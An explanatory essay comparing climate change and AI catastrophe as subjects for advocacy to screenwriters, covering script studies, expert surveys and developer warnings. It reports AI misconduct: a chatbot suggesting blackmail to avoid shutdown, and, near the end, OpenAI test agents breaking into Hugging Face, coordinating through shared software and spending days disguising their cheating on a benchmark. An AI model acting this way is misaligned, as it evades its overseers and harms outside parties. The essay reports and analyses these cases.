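# Differences between climate change and AI catastrophe for advocacy through film and television

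## What did climate advocates ask of screenwriters, and what did the request assume?

Entertainment advocacy is outside groups' efforts to influence what films, series and other popular fiction show about an issue. Groups in the United States have long done this on behalf of public health, immigrants, gay people and many other causes. Climate groups took it up in earnest around 2019. They gave screenwriters research, expert contacts and story ideas, and asked them to include climate change in stories that had so far left it out. People who fear that advanced AI could do enormous harm now also want to reach a mass audience, and they could use the climate campaign as a model. How well it would suit their purpose depends on how similar the two problems are.

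AI catastrophe means harm from advanced AI on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. It could result from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a small example from an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to stop people from shutting it down. Present harms are a separate category and cover the damage AI already does, such as deepfakes, lost work or unauthorised actions by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision).

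### The missing subject

The climate campaign based its case on a count of how often scripts mentioned climate change. In *A Glaring Absence*, Giaccardi, Rogers and Rosenthal (2022) searched 37,453 scripts of television episodes and films from 2016 to 2020 for 36 words and phrases connected with climate change, from "fossil fuel" and "sea level" to "save the planet". At least one appeared in 1,046 scripts, or 2.8%. The phrase "climate change" appeared in 0.6%. The word "dog" appeared almost 13 times as often as all 36 terms together. Scripts that raised the subject rarely took it further. When climate change came up, the fossil fuel industry was also mentioned 12% of the time, and something an individual could do about climate change 8% of the time.

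The 2.8% figure is rough. Giaccardi and colleagues did not check whether each mention concerned the climate, so they may have overcounted by including, for example, a superhero's vow to save the planet from aliens. They may also have undercounted, because a keyword search cannot detect a dried-out reservoir or solar panels in the background. Good Energy, a nonprofit consultancy that advises screenwriters on climate stories, funded the research and had an obvious use for a low number.

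Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and his team watched 250 of the most-rated films of the past decade and found some acknowledgement of climate change in 13% of them, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Is the Backdrop to Our Lives*. That is a higher share than searching scripts had found, but by either method most screen fiction left the subject out. Schneider-Mayerson has also worked with Good Energy, so his study is not a fully independent check.

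### The request to writers

Anna Jane Joyner, who had spent most of her career in communications for environmental organisations, started Good Energy in 2019. Nugent (2022), in *Imagine if Hollywood Actually Made Realistic Climate Stories*, traces the idea partly to a phone call with Alex Maggio, a writer on the political drama *Madam Secretary*. Maggio wanted to base a character on Joyner and her attempts to persuade her father, an evangelical pastor, that climate change is real. In April 2022 Good Energy published a free online playbook for screenwriters. Its funders included Bloomberg Philanthropies, the Sierra Club and the Walton Family Foundation, and more than 100 film and television writers gave feedback on it, according to The Independent's *Hollywood missing the drama in climate change, group says*.

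Climate advocates asked for modest changes to a very large number of scripts. Good Energy's *What You'll Get Out of This Playbook* invites writers to bring climate into projects already under way, at any point in the script, as well as to invent new climate stories. Joyner described a spectrum that runs from an exterior shot of a building that happens to include solar panels, through a character's passing mention of the climate, to a plot driven by it. Nugent reports that Joyner wanted half of all scripts to contain some climate reference by 2030. In *Scriptnotes, Episode 547* (August, 2022), Quinn Emmett, a screenwriter who helped with the playbook, was careful not to scold. He told the podcast's host, John August, that Hollywood's writers were the best in the world at this and that even one added line would be welcome.

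The playbook was also meant to change the tone of climate stories. Good Energy had found that writers equated climate stories with apocalypse stories. Joyner told August that the stock characters were the scold who shames people over plastic straws and the ecoterrorist. The playbook instead suggests smaller situations, such as elderly parents who refuse to leave a ranch in wildfire country, or a teenager who skips school to go on strike with his crush. Joyner argued that romance and comedy continue in a warming world, so warming belongs in romances and comedies. She also told The Independent that when a character viewers already like casually mentions the climate, viewers learn that they can talk about it too, an effect she thought a disaster film could not have.

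August offered some precedents for the idea that what people see on screen can change their behaviour. Characters stopped smoking on screen and fewer people now smoke, and designated drivers became familiar in films and series. He also gave the less happy example of jurors who expect perfect forensic evidence because they have watched *CSI*. These are one screenwriter's impressions, and smoking in particular fell for many reasons unrelated to film.

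Other organisations have done similar work. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, launched its own Hollywood programme, Rewrite the Future, in January 2020. Hollywood, Health & Society, an outreach programme at the University of Southern California (USC), provides tipsheets, gatherings for writers and screenwriting contests, according to the Norman Lear Center's *Climate Change & Storytelling*. The Sustainable Entertainment Alliance, a consortium of large film, television and streaming companies, partners with USC Public Exchange on climate storytelling research. C21Media's *Bafta Albert calls Climate Content Pledge ‘vital’ as COP31 talks collapse* (2026) reports that broadcasters, streamers and producers in Britain and Ireland renewed a Climate Content Pledge five years after first signing it.

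### What had changed by late 2026

The share of scripts that mention the climate has risen only slightly. A count published by USC and Good Energy in November 2026 put it at 3.2%, up 0.4 percentage points (a 14% increase) from the earlier share, according to Marketplace's *Hollywood is talking (slightly) more about climate change* (2026). Marketplace dates the scripts to 2020–24, while tvxs.gr's *Κλιματική κρίση / «Πρωταγωνιστεί» σε ταινίες και σειρές αλλά κάτι λείπει* (2026) gives 35,120 scripts from 2021 to 2024. Cynthia Littleton, an editor at *Variety*, linked the rise to growth in production overall, but more productions would not by themselves raise the *share* of scripts that mention the climate. The new figure is also weak evidence of whether the playbook worked, because the playbook came out more than a year into the sampled period.

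Good Energy checks whether climate change exists in the story of each year's Oscar-nominated films and whether a character knows about it. By Good Energy's count, 5 of the 16 eligible films (31%) passed in 2026, compared with 10% in 2025 and 23% in 2024, as Valori's *Hollywood vede il clima. Ma non lo premia ancora* (2026) reports. Climate-Colored Goggles' *Climate change goes to the Oscars* (2026) counts only four, because nobody in *Sirāt*, which is set in a drought-stricken desert, shows any awareness of global warming. With 16 films, a single title changes the rate by about six points, so these figures are weak evidence of a trend.

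In Heatmap News' *There Are Suddenly a Lot of Climate Movies* (2026), Jeva Lange accepts that climate films are currently prominent, but she calls herself a sceptic of the form, partly because its characters are often mouthpieces for big ideas. A keyword count does not show whether a scene is good or just lectures the audience.

### What AI-risk groups have tried

In online discussions, some people worried about AI have argued for using fiction. They credit two 1983 productions, *WarGames* and *The Day After*, with changing Ronald Reagan's mind about cyberattacks and nuclear war. But most of the organised effort has gone into online video.

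The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced content creators that ended with an event in Berkeley, California. Fellows had to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 projects through a digital media accelerator, on which it planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays established YouTube creators because they reach far more viewers than its own channel does. All the videos on its channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million.

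Some of this work comes close to storytelling. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel has more than 300,000 subscribers, has moved from covering the AI industry to making narrative videos, including some about how superhuman AI might take over the world. The trailer for a documentary, *The AI Doc*, has been viewed 5.8 million times on YouTube. But sponsoring a video differs from advising a screenwriter. The sponsor picks the creator, pays to have the subject covered and sees the audience figures within days. A consultant to a television series has far less say, since the writers decide what to use and the studio decides what to make, and the result may not reach viewers for years.

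The audiences are different too. ControlAI helped make a video called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", and presumably most people who clicked on it were somewhat curious about the subject. Schneider-Mayerson's favourite example is a scene in *Happy Death Day*, a comedy about a student who keeps reliving the day of her murder, in which a campus activist asks her to help stop global warming. He told Inside Climate News that people who give no thought to the climate will see that scene because they came for a slasher film.

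AI-risk groups may need that kind of audience more than climate groups did. Giaccardi and colleagues found that nearly half of the people they surveyed wanted climate storylines, but they surveyed only Americans who were already alarmed, concerned or cautious about warming. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, says the public ranks existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships.

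None of the organisations in The Philadelphia Inquirer's account runs a consultancy for screenwriters, publishes a playbook for them or counts how often scripts touch on AI risk. Smaller efforts may exist, since an article about influencers could easily miss a few advisers who talk privately to writers. On this evidence, though, AI-risk groups have no effort as large as the climate one, in which several organisations have worked on scripts for years with backing from studios and broadcasters.

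### Five assumptions

Anyone building such a programme for AI would therefore borrow heavily from climate advocacy, including the assumptions behind its request to screenwriters. Good Energy's request makes most sense if five things are true, though it did not publish them as conditions. Each needs to be tested separately for AI.

The basic facts of climate change are settled, so a writer who gives a character a line about warming does not have to take sides in a scientific dispute. Giaccardi and colleagues could open with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body with scientists from 195 countries, and Good Energy could send writers to its library of experts without much worry that they would disagree on the basics. The trouble was political. Maggio told Nugent that network executives began to fear alienating audiences after climate change became a partisan issue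 in the late 1990s, and that a generation of writers absorbed the fear. A consultant on AI would need to know whether experts could support a writer in the same way.

Audiences can recognise climate change in their daily lives. According to figures cited by Giaccardi and colleagues, 40% of Americans in 2021 lived in a county that suffered a fire, flood or other climate-related disaster, and 80% experienced a heat wave. A sitcom character can complain about wildfire smoke without having to explain it. It is harder to think of a similar complaint about losing control of AI.

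The request assumed that climate change is missing from the screen. If 97% of scripts never touch on an issue, adding mentions of it is a sensible remedy. AI is already a common subject of film, and the Future of Life Institute has complained about the Terminator images that tend to accompany it. Advocates concerned about AI may therefore need to correct how stories portray it instead.

Giaccardi and colleagues urged writers to show action, arguing that audiences want it and that people need to believe change is possible. Climate writers can show many things viewers could do themselves, such as driving an electric car or joining a school strike. But the 2026 study found that entertainment still focuses more on consequences and individual actions than on large-scale solutions, according to tvxs.gr. It is not obvious what equivalent action or solution a story about AI could show.

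The request also assumed that the industry had no strong interest of its own in the issue. This was not entirely true of climate, since some people in Hollywood worried that carmakers and oil companies would take their advertising elsewhere. But studios don't sell oil, and they could sign a climate pledge without questioning their basic way of making films. AI, however, is a tool that studios can use to make films, and the writers receiving the request may see it as a threat to their jobs.

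## Do experts agree about AI catastrophe as they do about climate change?

Almost all climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. AI researchers have no such agreement about AI catastrophe, and their estimates of its probability run from near zero to near certainty. This makes it harder to advise screenwriters on AI than on climate, where Good Energy could rely on an expert consensus. An expert consensus is agreement among nearly all qualified researchers on a stated claim, which surveys, reviews of papers or joint assessments can show. But the contrast is smaller than it looks, because people usually compare the best-supported claim about the climate with the most extreme claim about AI.

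### What climate scientists agree on

Researchers have measured agreement on climate change both by reading scientists' papers and by asking scientists directly. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013) analyzed the abstracts of 11,944 papers published between 1991 and 2011. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of warming. Of the rest, 97.1% attributed it to people. Critics objected to leaving out the papers that took no position, but scientists rarely restate what their readers already accept. When Cook and colleagues asked scientists to rate their own papers, far fewer were rated neutral, and agreement among the rest was almost the same.

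Agreement has since grown. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature*, drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical. Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus revisited*, surveyed earth scientists and received 2,780 replies, a response rate of about a quarter. Of all respondents, 91% agreed that human activity is the main cause of warming, as did close to 99% of the confirmed climate experts among them.

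The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) puts this agreement in a form that outsiders can cite. Scientists assess published research for the IPCC, which does none of its own, and governments then approve the summary line by line, so even oil-producing states have accepted the wording. The consensus took decades to reach its present strength. In 1995 the IPCC wrote only of a "discernible" human influence. It raised its stated confidence in each major assessment that followed, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal".

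### What AI researchers have said

The longest-running evidence on AI comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016, it has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). This is close to AI catastrophe as defined here, but it excludes mass death from which humanity recovers.

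*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It had invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median answer to the general question was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

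In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked AI experts and superforecasters about a different outcome, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the results. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project in which the institute brought together 22 people who already disagreed about the danger.

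| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026 (Insider.gr) | Death of at least 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
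| Superforecasters, 2026 (Insider.gr) | Death of at least 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.1% / 0.88% / 2.4% |
| Concerned experts (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*) | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, mainly superforecasters (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*) | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |

Few AI researchers name extinction as their main worry when a survey doesn't prompt them with it. A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI and let them answer in their own words. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3.4% of 3,718 responses named existential risk and another 4.0% named alignment or control. Malicious use came first at 10.6%. This does not contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a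 person can put a 10% chance on extinction and still worry more about fraud or lost jobs. But it suggests that catastrophe is not what most of the field thinks about first.

The range is wider still among the best-known researchers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates that run from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long argued that people cannot control superhuman AI. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who give much higher estimates of 20% and 10–20%. Unlike AI companies, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to human-level intelligence, yet he has called for strict regulation of AI.

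AI's nearest equivalent to the IPCC reports is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and about 30 governments support. Its second edition, published in 2026, reviews the research on loss of control and records that experts disagree about how likely it is. Governments do not approve its text line by line, as they do with IPCC summaries, so it carries less political weight.

### Why a 10% median is not a consensus

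The 97% figure for climate is the share of papers that endorse a claim, while the 10% figure for AI is the median probability that respondents gave to an event. The median doesn't show how much respondents agree, because it would be the same whether everyone answered 10% or half answered zero and the other half answered 20%.

The actual answers were far apart. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, with some answers reaching 100%. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything and that outsiders have no consensus to trust.

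Expressing the AI answers as shares of researchers makes the comparison fairer. Portfolio reports that 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Hanania's quartiles imply that about three-quarters put the chance at 1% or more. That is a clear majority for taking the danger seriously, but it is well short of the agreement on warming, and it depends on setting the threshold very low.

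Hanania's conclusion goes too far in one respect, because people who disagree about the probability of human extinction may still agree about what to do. A reader replied to his article that a 2% chance and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, since both are far too high. The survey partly supports this reply, as 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. But they split almost evenly on the speed of AI development, with 34% preferring a faster global pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

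The survey's respondents may also not represent the field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. If others refused for the same reason, the respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole. AI Impacts defends the method in its *FAQ*. In 2023, it randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the extinction question, and every version produced a median of 5% or 10%. This is good evidence that the exact wording of the question matters little, but it does not correct for differences between the people who replied and those who did not.

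The survey could also be biased in the other direction. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues where it finds names. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, which is a long time in this field.

A smaller, more recent poll suggests that experts still disagree. Cybernews, a technology publication, surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more, while nearly half expected AI to have a good effect on humanity overall. The sample's margin of error is about ten percentage points, not counting any bias in who replied.

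### Explaining a trend and forecasting a first

Experts disagree about AI catastrophe partly because they are predicting something that has not happened, while scientists who attribute warming to people are explaining temperatures already recorded. Climate scientists can run models with and without human emissions and see which version matches the record. They can also look for patterns that distinguish greenhouse gases from other causes. For example, a brighter sun would warm the upper atmosphere as well as the lower, but the stratosphere has cooled while the air below it has warmed. Scientists can repeat these tests with each new year of data.

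Nobody can test a claim about human extinction from AI in this way, because AI has never caused one. Forecasters have to reason through a series of uncertain steps, and modest differences at each step multiply. Suppose a catastrophe requires that companies build AI more capable than people, that this AI pursues goals the companies did not intend, and that people then fail to stop it. Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely, given the ones before, gets a total of 51%. The total is 12.5% for someone who gives each step 50%, and 0.1% for someone who gives each 10%. The highest total is about 500 times the lowest, although neither forecaster has made an arithmetic mistake or overlooked a known fact.

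Researchers' other forecasts about AI are also unstable. The AI Impacts surveys ask when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022, respondents saw an even chance of this by 2059. A year later the date was 2047, and by the end of 2024 it was 2042. But when the latest survey asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two questions differ in their details, but Portfolio notes that the survey's own organisers are unsure why the answers are 56 years apart. If answers about timing depend this much on phrasing, answers about extinction deserve caution as well.

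More discussion may not bring experts much closer to agreement. In the adversarial collaboration, concerned experts and sceptics worked through each other's arguments, and neither side moved far towards the other. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer, with the sceptics giving a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause severe harm such as extinction, a collapse in population or very low wellbeing. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage.

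None of this shows that the danger is small. People were warming the planet before scientists could confidently attribute the warming to them. But climate scientists could gather evidence while warming was still moderate. Direct evidence of an extinction would come too late, so the case for acting on AI has to rest on probabilities in a way that the basic case for acting on climate change no longer does.

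### Comparing like with like

The claim that people are warming the planet is about the present, so it is more useful to compare it with a claim about present-day AI than with the claim that AI may kill everyone. The latter is about an extreme future and is better compared with a claim about an extreme climate future.

Some facts about AI are also well established. People use it to make deepfakes, and AI systems sometimes act against their developers' wishes, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Companies and investigators have documented these facts, so a writer can use them without a survey of experts. Researchers also widely agree on some concerns. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% said that the use of AI to spread false information, including deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. This is a judgement about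 priorities, though, so it is not quite equivalent to a finding in physics.

Climate experts disagree more about how much warming to expect than about its cause. *The Guardian* asked IPCC authors in 2024 how much warming they expected this century, and 380 replied. About three-quarters expected at least 2.5°C above pre-industrial levels, and only 6% thought the world would meet the international goal of 1.5°C. These scientists disagreed about politics and technology as well as physics, but they were all estimating the same measurable quantity, and most of their answers were within a couple of degrees of each other. AI researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

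The most extreme climate claims are also in dispute. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers had neglected the possibility that warming could cause societies to collapse or even humans to go extinct. *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022) replied that climate research had, if anything, given too much attention to extreme scenarios. No IPCC report gives an agreed probability that civilisation will collapse. Screenwriters therefore have no more of a consensus to cite for human extinction from warming than for extinction caused by a hostile AI.

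Still, the extreme claims about AI and climate change do not have equal support. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to assume that AI advances rapidly by 2030 and estimate the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100. The median expert gave 10% for a catastrophe related to AI and 15% for one from any cause. If that is right, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and everything else together account for only the remainder. However, the estimates assume rapid progress, and experts on AI may overrate the danger they know best.

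The like-for-like comparison helps AI advocates less than it seems to. Climate advocates can say most of what they want while keeping to the settled claim, and Good Energy discouraged apocalypse stories. People worried about AI catastrophe care most about the extreme outcome. If they keep to undisputed facts, they can help a writer with a storyline about deepfakes or a misbehaving agent, but they leave out the catastrophe they wanted to warn about.

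### Does it matter whether the public hears of a consensus?

Climate communicators have often used consensus messaging, which means telling people how many experts agree on a claim to change their beliefs. A typical message is one sentence stating that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. The theory is that most people underestimate this agreement, and that correcting them will lead them to accept the science, worry more and support action.

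Experiments support the first part of the theory better than the rest. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change and other contested subjects. Consensus messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but raised belief in the facts themselves by only 0.12, a small one. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern among 10,527 people. The standard message shifted perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations and beliefs about climate change by between 0.06 and 0.10. It had no direct effect on support for public action. A second version, which added that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis, worked no better.

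AI advocates could not copy the message without misleading people. An accurate version might say that half of the AI researchers who answered a survey gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. No one appears to have tested such a message on the scale of the climate experiments, and the climate results may not apply to it. Viewers who had never thought about the subject might be shocked that the figure is so high. Others might notice that the other half gave lower figures and conclude that experts are divided, which is the impression oil companies once tried to create about warming.

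If citing the near-unanimous consensus on climate shifts beliefs by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, AI advocates lose less persuasive power by lacking one than they might fear. Films rarely mention survey results anyway. The lack of consensus mainly hurts advocates when they deal with studios, because an AI consultant cannot reassure a nervous executive that the science on catastrophe is settled, as a climate consultant can about climate change.

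### When the developers issue the warnings

AI advocates can instead tell that executive that many of the people who build AI say it could kill everyone. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio, two of the three so-called godfathers of AI, also signed it. BBC's *AI threats* noted at the time that the third, LeCun, regarded such prophecies as nonsense.

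The warnings became blunter in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research there, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

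Fossil fuel companies behaved very differently from AI companies. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that Exxon's own scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed, and found that between 63% and 83% of them were accurate. In public, the company stressed how uncertain the science was. A 1998 plan drafted at the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, defined victory partly as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. AI advocates can quote AI companies on the danger, while climate advocates had to overcome a campaign of denial by the companies responsible.

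People usually find a warning more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests, and a researcher who gives up a job at Anthropic has plainly sacrificed something. It is less clear that a chief executive sacrifices anything by issuing a warning. Saying that a product could overpower humanity also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors and discourage smaller rivals. Stephanie Hare, a researcher on AI ethics, told the BBC in 2023 that if developers really believe their warnings, they should stop building the technology. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said three years later that the companies could stop without waiting for one another. Coxon accused his former employers of playing down the power of what they were building, so the contrast with Exxon may apply better to individual employees than to the companies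 themselves.

The employees who speak up are not a random sample either. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that investigates dangerous AI behaviour, has published interviews with twelve current and former staff of the three leading companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found the interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety teams are over-represented. Many people join a safety team because they already fear the technology. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

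These warnings still count as evidence, though they can't show what most experts believe. They come from people who have seen systems that outsiders have not, the group that AI Impacts thinks its survey may be missing. They show that serious people inside the AI industry think a catastrophe is possible, which is enough to answer an executive who dismisses the idea as science fiction.

### What a consultant can tell a writer

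The expert a writer consults largely determines what they hear about AI catastrophe. A writer who talks only to Yampolskiy will probably make a different film from one who talks only to LeCun. Audiences at AI events can be just as unrepresentative. Before a discussion of existential risk at Harvard, attendees put the risk at a median of around 50%, far above what AI researchers estimated. A consultant could reduce the problem by always offering the writer two advisers who disagree and explaining how each adviser's view compares with the surveys.

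The consultant could also help writers to handle numbers. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe makes little sense without an outcome, a date and any conditions, but people tend to drop these when they repeat it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70%, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's estimate of about 50% had no date. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article misstates Hubinger's timeframe as "this decade", when he had said within the next decade. Dialogue has less room for qualifications than a newspaper does, so it would be safer for a character to state the estimate as her own belief than for the film to present it as what scientists think.

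Writers can use a risk even when experts disagree about it. Medical dramas regularly have a surgeon tell a patient that there is a one in ten chance of dying during the operation, and viewers understand both that the patient will probably live and that the operation is frightening. Disagreement can also be part of the story. Two old colleagues, both reasonable, could argue because they have read the same research and reached estimates more than a hundred times apart, as the two groups in the adversarial collaboration did. This is harder to do in the passing mention that climate advocates often ask for, because a single line usually has room for only one side.

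Some stories can avoid the question of how likely an AI catastrophe is. In *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, published in the Hollywood trade publication TheWrap, Cheng (2026) argues that it matters more to ask why nobody has yet put the AI companies under proper oversight. A series about an inspector who cannot get a straight answer from an AI company would not have to take a position on whether the danger is 1% or 50%. It could also use a point on which the Forecasting Research Institute's optimists and pessimists agreed, that slower progress would make a catastrophe less likely.

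## Are the harms of AI visible enough for everyday stories?

Many of AI's present harms would fit easily into an everyday story. Viewers will immediately understand a character losing work to a chatbot or getting a call from a scammer who has copied her son's voice. But these harms are not small versions of AI catastrophe the way a flood is a small version of what a much hotter world would bring. An AI system that acts against its developers' wishes comes closer. OpenAI's agents did this on a large scale in July 2026, but it happened on servers, where only specialists could see it.

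### How a flood represents climate change

When a script includes a heatwave, a grandmother can remark that summers were never like this, and the scene can continue. A flood also gives the writer a plot, because people have to leave the house and one of them may refuse.

Attribution scientists study whether warming contributed to a particular heatwave or flood by estimating how much it changed the event's probability. They first define the event, such as the hottest three days of the year in a region. They then use weather records and climate models to estimate how likely an event that severe is today, and how likely it would have been without human greenhouse gas emissions. If the chance in any year is 10% now and would have been 2% without warming, warming has made the event five times as likely.

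World Weather Attribution, an international group of scientists, often publishes such estimates within weeks. It found that the heat that struck the Pacific Northwest in June 2021 would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming. But it found little sign that warming was behind the drought that contributed to a food crisis in southern Madagascar the same year.

Floods are harder to attribute to climate change than heat is, since rainfall is more erratic and the damage depends on drains, dams and where people have built. But air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so the heaviest rain gets heavier. If warming continues, the process that worsens a flood today will make later floods even worse. A scene about a flood therefore shows viewers part of the actual danger, even if some see only bad weather.

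### Is a deepfake a small AI catastrophe?

Some harms of AI are visible in everyday life, as wildfire smoke is for climate change. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), half of Americans feared that AI could cost someone in their household their job. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) that he could picture a train of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. A writer could give that line to a character with few changes.

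But a deepfake does what its maker wants, which is the opposite of a loss of control. The remedies also differ, since better detection of fakes would do nothing about a misaligned system, and a perfectly obedient system would still make deepfakes for anyone who asked. Job losses, too, usually result from an employer's decision to replace someone. A deepfake and an AI takeover may have little in common beyond the technology, whereas a mild flood and a terrible one have the same cause.

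Some researchers argue for a closer connection. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways present-day systems could add to existing dangers. A convincing fake video, for instance, could inflame a nuclear standoff. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden AI catastrophe from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken societies until some shock brings them down. If she is right that the accumulative kind is possible, deepfakes could contribute to it. But viewers would not learn this from a scene about one deepfake. The story would have to follow the damage through several more steps.

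An AI agent that breaks rules to complete a task is a better small-scale example because it already acts against its developers' wishes. Advocates who want a counterpart to the flood should look for one among early signs of loss of control.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Extinction from AI is still hypothetical, but AI agents have already broken into another company's computers without anyone telling them to. Critics have often dismissed the danger as speculative. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the *Washington Post* published an article that called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk".

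OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the incident happened. OpenAI was measuring how well its models, including an unreleased one, could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible.

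On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks found a way to leave messages in shared software, where other agents could read them. More than 50 agents had posted there within hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. The agents quickly worked out how the test generated its answers, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. They then spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate.

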